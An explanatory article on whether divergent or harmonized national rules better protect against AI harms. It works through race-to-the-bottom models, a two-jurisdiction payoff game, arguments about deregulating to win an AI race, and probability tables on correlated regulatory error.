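# Regulatory Diversity versus Harmonization as a Strategy for AI Safety

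## What regulatory diversity and harmonization mean for AI

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, official guidance and agreements with companies. Their rules differ across jurisdictions, which are territories with the power to make their own rules, such as countries, the European Union (EU) and US states. Regulatory diversity means that jurisdictions apply different rules to the same AI activity. Harmonization means making those rules the same or equivalent, by treaty, shared standard, higher-level law or imitation. Regulators of banks, medicines and aircraft have faced this choice for decades. For AI, it has become a question of whether separate rules or a common rule would better protect people from accidents, misuse and other harm.

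The choice between regulatory diversity and harmonization matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. A few companies build them and offer them worldwide, so a rule in one jurisdiction, or the absence of one, can change what people in many others receive.

### Who makes the rules

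National governments write most of the binding rules on AI, but the EU also legislates for all its member states. In the United States, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and individual states have written their own. Enforcement is also spread across many bodies. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) lists the European Commission's AI Office, the EU's data protection supervisor and national authorities as enforcers of the EU's AI Act. The United States has no single AI regulator, while China's main one is the Cyberspace Administration.

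Private and semi-public bodies add many more rules. Lawyers call binding legislation and regulation "hard law", and use "soft law" for standards, certifications, codes of conduct and statements of principle. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites one dataset of more than 200 US state and federal AI laws and regulations, and another of more than 1,400 international standards on AI or related matters.

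A law binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A technical standard is a document from a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that sets out rules or characteristics for products and methods. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. A company's voluntary policy binds only the company that adopts it, and the company can usually change it. One example is the accord that the heads of major AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, pledging independent audits and board-level oversight of their most advanced models. Companies that fall short face no penalty, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026).

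In practice, these instruments depend on one another. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially listed "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance some other way. Much of the law's practical content therefore depends on two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems. Companies in 27 countries can thus share a legal text and still lack a common account of how to comply with it.

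### From identical rules to no coordination

Harmonization comes in degrees. Suppose jurisdictions A and B both have an interest in whether developers test a frontier model before release, say for its ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

| Degree | What A and B agree on | What a developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | The test, the pass mark and the timing | Runs one test and releases in both |
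| Minimum floor | A test that both must require, though either may ask for more | Passes the shared test, plus a cyberattack test that only B requires |
| Mutual recognition of rules | Each accepts a model that the other has approved under its own, different rule | Satisfies either A or B and releases in both |
| Mutual recognition of test results | Each keeps its own rule but accepts reports from the other's laboratories | Meets both rules, using laboratories in one place |
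| Informal cooperation | Officials exchange methods and findings | Meets each rule separately |
| No coordination | Nothing | Tests for release in A and, if B has no rule, releases there untested |

Jurisdictions can arrive at identical rules by several routes. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, a guide for regulators from an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes negotiating inside or outside a joint institution, adopting another jurisdiction's rule, and referring to a common rule from an outside body. Rules can also converge without agreement through the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread worldwide because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere or because governments copy them. Within the United States, federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal testing rule could set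 only a floor, leaving states free to demand more, or it could also set a ceiling by forbidding them to do so. People on both sides of a debate may call either one a "national standard", so it is hard to infer the level of protection from the term alone.

The OECD observes that common rules are rarely enforced uniformly, citing EU directives, which member states have to write into national law and then enforce themselves. In the example above, A's regulator might employ engineers who rerun the weapons test, while B's regulator files the developer's report without reading it. The same rule would then provide less protection in B than in A.

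Mutual recognition lets each jurisdiction keep its own rule, but the OECD finds that jurisdictions rarely recognise each other's rules outside the EU, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and a few narrow cases such as organic food. Most agreements cover only testing and certification, and they work where the underlying rules are already close and the regulators trust each other. Mutual recognition could also reduce safety. If two jurisdictions accept each other's approvals, a developer can choose the easier test and sell in both markets, so the weaker rule may end up governing both. A minimum standard that both rules had to meet would limit this.

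Recognition of test results has a better precedent. Under an OECD system for chemicals, countries accept safety data from one another's laboratories. This and shared testing tools together save more than €309 million a year. The system depends on agreed test methods, so a similar system for AI would need agreed methods for testing models.

### Four claims about what happens

Most arguments for or against harmonization rest on one or more of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

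Companies can exploit differences between rules through regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how an activity takes place so that a weaker rule applies to it. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He argues that if one country demands strict stress-testing of advanced models and another does not, developers might move their work to the laxer country. He presents this as a possibility and names no developer that has done it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) calls such relocation "regulatory flight". A company can also use arbitrage without relocating, by launching a product first where no test is required.

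In a race to the bottom, governments successively weaken their rules because each fears losing business to the others. This differs from arbitrage, although writers often conflate the two. A government may relax its rules for fear of losing companies that never intended to leave, and companies may leave even if no government weakens its rules. Governments also relax rules for reasons unrelated to a race. For example, a legislature may repeal a testing duty because the test was useless, or because domestic firms lobbied against it for reasons other than foreign competition. Establishing that a race occurred therefore requires evidence that governments were responding to each other.

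One argument for diversity is that differing rules produce useful knowledge. If jurisdiction A requires outside experts to test a model and jurisdiction B lets the developer test it, comparing the results could show which method finds more dangers. The OECD's guide says harmonization may stifle innovation in regulatory approaches. But diversity has this benefit only if somebody records what happened under each rule and other governments act on it. And if an AI developer builds a single model to satisfy the strictest jurisdiction and sells it everywhere, a good safety record in a lax jurisdiction is not evidence for the lax rule.

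The remaining claim is that a common rule can spread a mistake and make it last. Correlated error is the same mistake made in many places at once because they all follow the same rule or method. For example, if the shared weapons test overlooks a danger, so does every jurisdiction that relies on it. Lock-in is the persistence of a rule or standard after a better one is known, because changing it is difficult or requires joint agreement. Correlated error can occur as soon as a rule takes effect, and lock-in determines how long the error lasts. Faveri and colleagues describe the trade-off for anyone drafting an AI rule today. A new and distinct rule can improve on what exists but complicates matters for companies, while copying an existing rule makes matters simpler but "further ingrains existing rules".

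All four claims could be true at once. Arbitrage and races would be reasons against diversity, while lost experiments and entrenched mistakes would be reasons against harmonization. The choice between them depends on how large each effect is and under what conditions it arises.

### Weakest-link risk and best-shot protection

The answer depends partly on how one jurisdiction's precautions affect people elsewhere. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) set out three ways separate efforts can combine into a good that everyone shares. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the protection each jurisdiction provides, and X the protection they all enjoy.

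- In the standard case, X is the sum of the efforts.
- Under the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, x₂, …), the smallest effort.
- Under the best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, x₂, …), the largest effort.

A weakest-link risk is a harm that reaches everyone if a single jurisdiction fails to prevent it. Suppose one country lets a developer release a model that anyone can download and that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Copies spread to other countries within hours, and strict testing there cannot recall them. Blomquist and colleagues compare the problem to disease surveillance, where a gap in one country endangers the rest.

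Best-shot protection covers everyone once a single jurisdiction achieves it. For example, if a government lab in one country finds a way around a widely used model's safeguards and publishes a fix, users in every country can benefit, including those whose governments did not look for such flaws.

Suppose, for example, that three jurisdictions provide protection of 8, 6 and 1 on some scale. Everyone then has a protection of 1 against a weakest-link risk and 8 from a best-shot safeguard. If all three adopt an identical rule at level 5, weakest-link protection rises from 1 to 5, but best-shot protection falls from 8 to 5. If they instead adopt 5 as a minimum floor, the levels become 8, 6 and 5, so weakest-link protection still rises to 5 and best-shot protection stays at 8. The floor gives the better result in this example, but the example assumes that governments can measure safety on one scale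 and agree on what counts as a 5, which are strong assumptions for AI.

Hirshleifer also found that, relative to the standard case, communities fall short of the ideal amount less severely under the weakest-link rule and more severely under the best-shot rule. This is because nobody gains by leaving the work to others when the smallest effort sets the level for all, whereas each member has a reason to wait for someone else when one success is enough. But the weakest-link result assumes that the members want the shared good. A jurisdiction that doubts the danger, or profits substantially from ignoring it, can still keep everyone's protection low.

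Many AI harms fit neither pattern. A biased recruitment tool mainly harms applicants in the places where employers use it, so a local rule can address much of the harm. The safety case for a common rule is weaker for such a tool than for a model that anyone can download.

### Safety, compliance cost and trade

Advocates of harmonization often combine arguments about safety, lower costs and easier trade. Marwala's article moves from the danger of evading stress tests to the legal bills of small companies, and then to countries' reluctance to adopt technology from regimes they distrust. The OECD's guide, by contrast, separates the control of cross-border risks from the economic gain of removing needless differences. It also divides a trader's costs into finding out what the rules are, adapting production to them, and proving compliance to each authority.

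These costs can be large. The OECD cites a 2018 survey in which financial institutions put the cost of regulatory divergence at 5 to 10 per cent of their annual turnover, with smaller firms hit hardest. The figure is based on firms' perceptions and covers only expense, so it does not show that divergent rules made banks less safe.

Harmonization can affect cost and safety differently. A common reporting form would save developers money without changing how rigorous their testing is. A demanding minimum standard could improve safety but make testing more expensive, and a low cap on what regulators can require could make testing cheaper but reduce safety. Compliance costs do affect safety when staff who would have tested models fill in overlapping forms instead, but whether this happens depends on a company's staff and budget, and has to be checked for each company.

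### The world's AI rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the broadest single law. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and most of the Act since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were postponed and will take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, state AI laws are taking effect, but Congress has not yet passed a federal one. California's SB 53, for example, has been in force since January 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that it carries penalties of up to $1 million. eNCA describes a voluntary federal scheme, created by a presidential order in June 2026, that lets developers give officials access to their strongest models up to 30 days early.

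China has no single AI law either, but it has many binding rules. Providers must register a service before launch if regulators think it could shape public opinion, and they must label AI-generated content. Singapore relies instead on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules, according to Chee.

Developers face different checks before release in Beijing, Brussels and Washington, and no agreement requires any of the three governments to accept another's checks. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance. Marwala wants governments to recognise one another's core safety standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* instead treats incompatible rules as lasting and argues that companies should learn to work with them.

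## Models of governments competing by weakening rules

A race to the bottom can start only if a government expects to gain from having weaker rules than its neighbours. Economists and lawyers studied this incentive in education, policing and air pollution policy long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Some concluded that competition between governments is harmless, or even useful, under certain conditions. Frontier AI violates several of those conditions, although many everyday uses of AI do not.

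### When competition does no harm

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, compared choosing a town to shopping. A family that wants good schools moves to a town that spends heavily on them, while someone else prefers a town with a municipal golf course. By moving, people reveal which public services they are willing to pay for, and local spending comes to match what residents want. Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and need not live near a job. He also assumed that each town tries to reach its best size, and that one town's services don't affect people in another.

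Tiebout dropped the last assumption later in the article. A town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers when its neighbour's policing is poor. Where such effects are large enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated". Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that a rigorous version of the theory holds only under assumptions so special that they make local public goods nearly private. When Bewley relaxed them, the result could be wasteful, or there could be no stable outcome.

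Governments that compete for AI developers want companies more than residents, so the model in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) fits their situation more closely. Each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Capital moves to wherever it earns most after tax, and workers stay put. More capital raises local wages, and pollution harms only the place that produces it. Suppose that a tighter limit would cost each resident $100 a year in wages, and that residents value the cleaner air at $120. The government keeps tightening the limit until the next improvement would cost as much as it is worth to residents. It also sets a tax that just covers the public services that capital uses. Oates and Schwab proved that both choices are best for society as a whole, provided that workers within each jurisdiction are alike.

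In 1992, the lawyer Richard Revesz used this model to attack a standard justification for federal environmental law in the United States, an argument he restated in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997). He argued that states in effect sell firms the right to locate within their borders, and compete partly by offering lax rules. Competition between sellers is usually good, so anyone who thinks it is destructive here has to explain why this case is different.

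Revesz accepted that competition between states can produce pollution rules that are too lax, but argued that it can also produce rules that are too strict. A state that makes a net profit from taxing capital will be too lax because each extra factory brings in revenue, while a state that subsidises factories will be too strict because each one costs it money. Industries in which large producers have lower unit costs can push standards either way. Revesz (1997) explained in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* that bargaining power can too, since a powerful firm can extract a rule that is too lax and a powerful state can impose one that is too strict. Some of these cases call for a federal minimum and others for a federal maximum.

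### Which conditions AI breaks

The most important assumption is that harm stays within the jurisdiction where it originates. This fails for weakest-link risks, such as a downloadable model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Oates and Schwab's result does not cover such spillovers, and Revesz did not think it did. He called them a compelling reason for central rules where the affected states cannot negotiate a solution.

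He added that a central rule has to address the spillover itself, and the US Clean Air Act of 1970 shows why. The Act limited air pollution in each area, but a state could meet the limits by sending its smoke elsewhere through tall chimneys. In 1970 the United States had two chimneys taller than 500 feet. By 1985 it had more than 180, including 23 taller than 1,000 feet. A common AI rule could fail similarly if it covered only models that a developer offers to customers at home, since the developer could release an untested model abroad.

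Frontier AI also does not fit the model's assumption of many small firms with constant costs. Training an AI system is expensive and copying it is cheap, so the largest developers have an advantage and there are few of them, which gives them bargaining power over a small country. But a large market such as the EU also has bargaining power, so by Revesz's reasoning the rules could end up too strict as well as too lax. A government that hopes to raise revenue by taxing AI profits also has a reason to under-regulate, while one that subsidizes developers to locate there has less reason to.

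The residents in these models also know how much pollution harms them. Few voters or governments can put a value on a rare catastrophe caused by a new AI model. If they set that value too low, the rules will be too weak even where no company can move.

The old conditions hold fairly well when harm is mostly local, as with a biased recruitment tool, because the government that permits the tool answers to the people the tool harms. Differences between jurisdictions' rules may then reflect what their residents want, and Revesz's challenge to advocates of a common minimum is strong.

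### A game with two jurisdictions

A simple game shows how the spillover and the gain from attracting business work together. Jurisdictions A and B each choose a strict or a lax rule for frontier models. If only one of them is lax, it takes business worth m from the other. Each lax jurisdiction causes harm of 4, and A and B bear half of it each. A strict jurisdiction causes no harm. With m = 3 the payoffs, A's first, are:

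| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | (0, 0) | (−5, 1) |
| **A lax** | (1, −5) | (−4, −4) |

If only A is lax, it gains 3 in business and bears 2 of the harm, which leaves it with 1. B loses 3 in business and bears the other 2, so it ends at −5. If both are lax, neither takes business from the other, and each bears half of a total harm of 8, so each ends at −4.

A does better by being lax whatever B does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B is strict, and −4 instead of −5 if B is lax. B faces the same choice, so both go lax and get −4, although both would get 0 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the structure Revesz attributes to the alleged race between states.

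Now let m = 1. If B is strict, A gets 1 − 2 = −1 by going lax, which is worse than the 0 it gets by staying strict. If B is lax, A gets −1 − 2 = −3 by staying strict, which is better than the −4 it gets by going lax. Both therefore stay strict without a treaty.

The same two comparisons give the general condition. If its neighbour is strict, a government does better by going lax when m − 2 > 0. If its neighbour is lax, it does better by going lax when −4 > −m − 2. Both reduce to m > 2, where 2 is the part of the harm that a lax jurisdiction inflicts on itself. A government therefore relaxes its rule when the business at stake is worth more to it than the harm it would suffer from its own laxity.

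The government's decision depends on how much damage it believes a lax rule causes. If officials think the harm is 1 instead of 4, they expect to bear only 0.5, so even m = 1 is enough to make them relax the rule.

A race can start without spillovers, although they make it easier to start. If the harm stayed entirely at home, a lax jurisdiction would bear all 4, and m = 3 would no longer be enough to start a race. With m = 5, the payoffs would be those in the table, and both jurisdictions would go lax. Oates and Schwab avoid this outcome because in their model the wages that a clean jurisdiction gives up are also output lost to society. In the game, business only moves between jurisdictions, so A's gain is B's loss and society gets nothing in return for the harm. Competition over AI therefore resembles the game more closely if lax rules only move existing developers around than if they produce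 new AI services.

### Market access, common floors and repeated dealings

A strict jurisdiction can lower m without its neighbour's consent. Suppose B admits only models that meet its rule, wherever the developer built them. A developer that moves to A must still comply to sell in B. If two-thirds of the business worth 3 depends on sales in B, A's lax rule attracts only the remaining 1, and A no longer gains by relaxing its rule. More generally, if a share q of the business depends on access to B, then m = 3(1 − q), which falls below 2 once q exceeds one third. The Brussels effect relies on the same incentive. But B's market must be valuable enough to justify compliance, and a developer may prefer to withhold a product from it. B also cannot stop its residents from downloading a model released for free in A, or prevent an accident inside a laboratory there.

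When m = 3, a minimum standard that binds both governments raises each one's payoff from −4 to 0. Each could still gain 1 by secretly breaking the agreement, so someone has to check compliance. When m = 1, the standard changes nothing in this game, and any mistake in it would only do harm.

Repeated interaction can partly substitute for a treaty. Suppose A and B make the choice every year, and each stays strict until the other relaxes, then stays lax for good. A government that relaxes first gains 1 this year and loses 4 in every later year. If it values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's, the later losses are worth 4d/(1 − d) today, which is more than 1 whenever d exceeds one fifth. Most governments are probably that patient. Each must also be able to see when the other has relaxed, which is harder to achieve because a regulator can leave a strict law in place and stop enforcing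 it.

Revesz raised a different objection to common floors: states compete on more than one rule. One state might have weak pollution rules and strong worker safety rules, while another has the reverse, with industry settled between them. A federal law requiring strong pollution rules everywhere would raise costs only in the first state, which might then weaken worker safety to keep its factories. If the law also fixed worker safety, states could compete on consumer protection, then liability, then taxes. Revesz concluded that only ending state autonomy would stop the race.

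For AI, a common testing rule might likewise push governments to compete through copyright exceptions, cheap electricity or tax relief. The objection is sound as a point about total welfare but weaker as a point about safety. Someone mainly concerned about a catastrophe that crosses borders could reasonably accept competition over taxes in exchange for ending competition over weapons tests.

### Giving companies moves of their own

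Companies in the game above simply go where the rule is lax, whereas Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, let them choose. They describe their model in words, with an order of moves but no numerical payoffs. It begins with a local game in which one government treats the rest of the world as fixed.

The government moves first and decides whether to regulate conduct inside its borders. It starts there because it has police, staff and information at home, and enforcing law abroad takes more resources. Companies then comply, leave the market or evade the rules by moving an activity to a place with lighter ones while still hoping to serve customers in the original country. Evasion is hard for a car maker, since officials can seize cars at a port, and much easier for a digital service. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use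 defence in copyright law, and offered the resulting service to readers in Europe. An AI developer could in principle train a model where the rules are lighter and offer it to customers elsewhere.

If companies evade a law, the government can then tolerate the evasion or extend the law to conduct abroad. The United States and the EU extended their cartel laws this way, prosecuting any agreement that raised domestic prices, wherever the companies made it. The US Congress did the same in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe.

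The local game can end in four ways:

- The government doesn't regulate, because it sees little harm or thinks that policing evasion would cost too much.
- Companies comply, because evasion is expensive or they expect the government to close the loophole.
- Some companies comply and others evade, and the government puts up with it.
- Companies withdraw from the market.

Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is relatively rare even among digital firms, partly because companies anticipate how the government would respond. In the earlier game, the threat of a law that applies abroad keeps m low.

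The global game adds two complications. First, a company that saves money by moving can share the savings with its new host through jobs, exports and taxes, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules weak. Lancieri and colleagues treat this as a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they govern. They cite Ireland, which drew technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the harm. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then tried to match Ireland. Second, governments may care about their position relative to rivals, and may then use regulation to keep foreign products out. This can make rules stricter and less compatible instead of causing a race to the bottom.

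Four international arrangements can follow. In a summary for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe when each is likely. The table's last column applies the earlier distinction between local and cross-border harm.

| Arrangement | When it tends to arise | Consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Compliance is cheap and scale matters little, so governments tolerate some evasion | Can handle local harms, but leaves weakest-link risks open |
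| Harmonization | Differences between rules have become costly | Depends on how strict the common rule is |
| Unilateral imposition (Brussels effect) | A large market regulates early, and separate product versions cost too much | Spreads that market's protection, along with its mistakes |
| Fragmentation | Governments put security or national control above economies of scale | Each government protects its own market, and gaps between them remain |

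They expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation between allies, because they think too much is at stake for the large powers to accept a single rule or let the EU write it. The model contains no magnitudes, so this forecast rests on their judgement of current politics as well as on the game.

Companies dislike conflicting requirements and may lobby for a common rule, possibly a weak one. Lancieri and colleagues call it the "real and ultimate risk" that harmonization comes about through such lobbying, at the public's expense. In the two-jurisdiction game, total harm is 0 if both jurisdictions are strict, 4 if one is lax and 8 if both are. A treaty that fixed both at lax would therefore be worse for safety than no treaty and one strict jurisdiction. It would also take away the strict jurisdiction's freedom to stay strict.

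### Does deregulating to win a race defeat itself?

In the United States and China, officials describe AI as a contest for military and strategic leadership as well as business, which makes m look much larger. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments remove safeguards now to win the lead and plan to write the rules afterwards. He argues that the policy fails by its own standard of national security, and he rejects all three premises it depends on.

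One premise of these models is that a lead lasts. Against this, Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper computation, openly released models and researchers who change jobs.

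These figures are better evidence that leads are short than that there is no lead. When two models both score near the top of a test, the test can't show much difference between them. As of December 2026, the best openly downloadable models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public models by some months. A lead of that size may matter little in most markets, but it could matter a great deal if a developer used it to speed up its own research. The benchmark figures can't show whether it would.

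The models also assume that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, and authorisation took 40 per cent less time than usual. The US medicines regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set deadlines. However, both cases compare a quick procedure with a slow one, so they don't show whether companies move faster with review than without it. Abiri also presents an investor survey as evidence about AI regulation, but the survey concerns digital assets.

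To show that China regulates too, Abiri mentions a mandatory security assessment that delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. But if leads last only months, as he argues, a six-month delay could use up a whole lead. This makes his argument that regulation does not hold countries back harder to defend, unless reviews are much faster than Baidu's. He does concede that badly designed rules are expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to US banks' costs.

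The remaining premise is that a country gains more security by developing advanced AI first than it loses by removing safeguards. Abiri disputes this by pointing to cheap disinformation and cyberattacks, then to help with biological weapons, and in the longer run to systems that nobody controls. If capabilities spread within months, unsafe ones do too, and the country that cut its safeguards is exposed to others' use of its own technology. This is his strongest argument, because it makes rapid diffusion a reason not to race. However, it depends on the safeguards working, and for biological weapons he relies mostly on expert warnings about what models may soon be able to do.

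"Defeats itself" can mean two things, and the policy advice depends on which is true. It may mean that all countries end up worse off when all deregulate. This is the prisoner's dilemma with m = 3, where a country that alone stays strict gets −5, the worst payoff in the table. Or it may mean that a country loses by deregulating even when its rival does not, as in the game with m = 1. Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win is not to play requires this second, stronger claim. If he is right, governments have to correct a mistake about their own interests and can do so without waiting for a treaty. If only the first claim is true, restraint requires an agreement, and it is reasonable for a government to demand one before acting. A model by Keith Jin Deng Chan and colleagues, which Abiri cites, gives the second claim some support because strict regulation became the best choice in it when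 foreign competition was intense.

The number of competitors also matters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to build the first very powerful AI. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The two-jurisdiction game suggests the same for governments. If ten jurisdictions shared the harm of 4 equally, a lax one would bear only 0.4, so a much smaller prize would tempt it. Tiebout needed many communities for competition to work well, but when harm crosses borders, having many of them makes restraint harder.

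### Limits of the models

None of these models gives a value for m. The game describes what happens on either side of m = 2, but finding out which side AI falls on requires evidence about companies. The answer may differ between a chatbot company that needs European customers and a laboratory that sells mainly to its own government.

The games also treat a government as one decision-maker with one purpose. A legislature may weaken a rule because a domestic company lobbied for the change, and Revesz pointed out that this can happen even when no company can move. Peter Swire, a legal scholar who disputes Revesz's conclusions, lists the quality of national politics as a separate reason for central rules. Around 1970, many Americans thought the states had failed badly on the environment. But a national government can fail in the same way, and its failure then affects every place the common rule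 covers.

In the two-jurisdiction game, a strict rule always prevents the harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a regulator sets minimum safety levels for two developers, a generalist and a specialist, who then decide how much to invest. The minimum can make the technology less safe, though if the regulator targets it well, it can improve safety and leave both developers better off. Two jurisdictions that agree on a floor could therefore stop undercutting each other but still set a floor that reduces safety.

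Formal work on AI regulation has only begun to include movement between jurisdictions. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators. It does not cover how companies relocate to avoid burdensome rules or how regulatory blocs compete, and lists both as future work. It also calls for tests against real behaviour. A test for a race to the bottom would have to show that companies move, or credibly threaten to, and that governments weaken their rules as a result.

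## Models of experimentation, shared error and lock-in

The games in the previous section assumed that governments know which rule is strict and that the strict rule works. Without that knowledge, a common rule is riskier because the governments that agree on it may all be wrong. The theoretical case for regulatory diversity starts from this problem. It is strong for some kinds of harm and weak for others. It also depends on jurisdictions using their freedom to try different approaches, which they often have little reason to do.

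### The argument from uncertainty

Bronk and Jacoby (2016), in *Uncertainty and the Dangers of Monocultures in Regulation, Analysis, and Practice*, build on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Risk has a probability that people can calculate, like the chance that a house burns down, while uncertainty concerns events so unlike earlier ones that nobody can calculate a probability. Innovation creates uncertainty because nobody knows what inventors will come up with or how others will respond. Bronk and Jacoby argue that no regulator of an innovative field can know in advance what best practice will turn out to be.

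The danger of a common rule is correlated error. Bronk and Jacoby compare it to planting a single high-yielding crop strain everywhere, which lets one new pest threaten the whole harvest. They also draw on investment theory, in which spreading money over several shares protects an investor only if the shares don't all fall at once. By the same logic, several rules protect people better than one only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances.

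They also make a less familiar claim, that shared rules can limit what regulators notice. A rule determines what companies measure and what officials collect, and after some years both groups think in its categories. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and their supervisors relied on similar risk models, which the international bank rules known as Basel II encouraged. When trouble began in August 2007, leading investment bankers reported that, by their models, the events were 25 standard deviations from normal, or practically impossible. A shared rule can therefore both cause a mistake and hide the evidence of it. The legal scholar Roberta Romano makes a related case against uniform bank-capital rules. In AI, if every jurisdiction required the same biological weapons test and collected only the scores, no regulator would have data on the dangers that the test did not cover.

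Bronk and Jacoby still call coordination "undoubtedly necessary" to limit the harm that one country's policy does to others and to stop countries from relying on others' prudence. They also accept that diversity has some unavoidable drawbacks, especially where one country's experiment strongly affects another. They think the benefits are most likely to outweigh the drawbacks when innovation makes the future hard to foresee, specialists' models shape what people in the field notice, and institutions exist to contain the harm that differences cause.

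Frontier AI clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third poorly, because no international body can stop one government's lax rule from harming another country's residents. Weakest-link risks also clearly have the strong cross-border effects that Bronk and Jacoby count against diversity. Their argument therefore supports different rules mainly for local harms.

Basel III, the successor to Basel II, includes one way to let rules differ between countries without letting companies escape them. A country can require banks to hold extra capital during a boom, and its rate then applies to all lending in that country, including by foreign banks. The equivalent for AI is the market-access rule in the two-jurisdiction game, which does not apply to downloadable models.

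Bronk and Jacoby present their argument as theoretical and admit that their examples don't settle it. One example is that Canada and several Asian economies, whose monetary policies and bank rules differed from those of the United States and Europe, came through the financial crisis relatively well. These countries also differed in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much their rules contributed.

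*Competition in AI Regulation* (Howell, 2024) applies the idea to AI. Howell argues that when an industry is new, nobody knows the best way to govern it, and competition between sets of rules shows which serve society best. She thought the worst outcome would be rapid convergence on one global set, with "all the AI regulatory eggs" in one basket. She feared that the EU's AI Act would bring this about through the Brussels effect, but it had not done so by December 2026.

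Howell's argument is stronger on the cost of rules than on safety. Her main evidence is that strict EU rules on broadband networks led to less and later investment than lighter US rules did, which is a finding about investment, not safety. Companies quickly notice when a rule is expensive, but a rule that fails to prevent a rare disaster may look successful for years. She also favours letting companies choose among voluntary standards while the industry is young. The surviving standards would then be the ones companies like, even though other people would suffer much of the harm from an accident.

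### Four jurisdictions and one hazard

Suppose four jurisdictions each require developers to test for a certain hazard, and each rule has a 0.2 probability of missing it. If all four use the same rule, they all catch the hazard with probability 0.8 and all miss it with probability 0.2.

Now suppose the four rules fail independently. The probability that all four miss the hazard is then 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, but the probability that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59.

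The table also covers the cases in between, where some jurisdictions share a rule.

| Number of independent rules among the four jurisdictions | Probability that all four miss the hazard | Probability that at least one misses it | Expected number that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.488 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.5904 | 0.8 |

The last column stays at 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 because each jurisdiction misses the hazard with probability 0.2, whatever the others do. Diversity doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes them less likely to happen together.

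Independent rules help with best-shot protection, where one success is enough. If any regulator that finds the hazard publishes it and the others act on the warning, the probability that the hazard goes unnoticed is 0.2 under a shared rule and 0.0016 under four independent ones. For a weakest-link risk, where one failure is enough to harm everyone, moving from a shared rule to four independent ones raises the probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.59.

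How a developer distributes a model can decide which of these applies. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw it worldwide once one regulator finds the fault, so a single good test can protect everyone. If people can download the model, a warning after release is too late, and a fault missed by one regulator can expose people everywhere. For a local harm such as a biased recruitment tool, the expected number of affected jurisdictions is the same whether rules are shared or independent, but independent rules would make it more likely that at least one jurisdiction got it right and could serve as an example.

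The calculation assumes that a shared rule would be as good as each separate rule, but real negotiations would change its quality. Governments that pooled their experts might write a better rule than any could alone, or they might bargain down to a worse one. For a weakest-link risk, a shared rule does better than the four independent rules as long as it misses the hazard less than 59 per cent of the time, so even a mediocre one would be an improvement. To match them at best-shot protection, it could miss the hazard no more than 0.16 per cent of the time, and few tests are that reliable.

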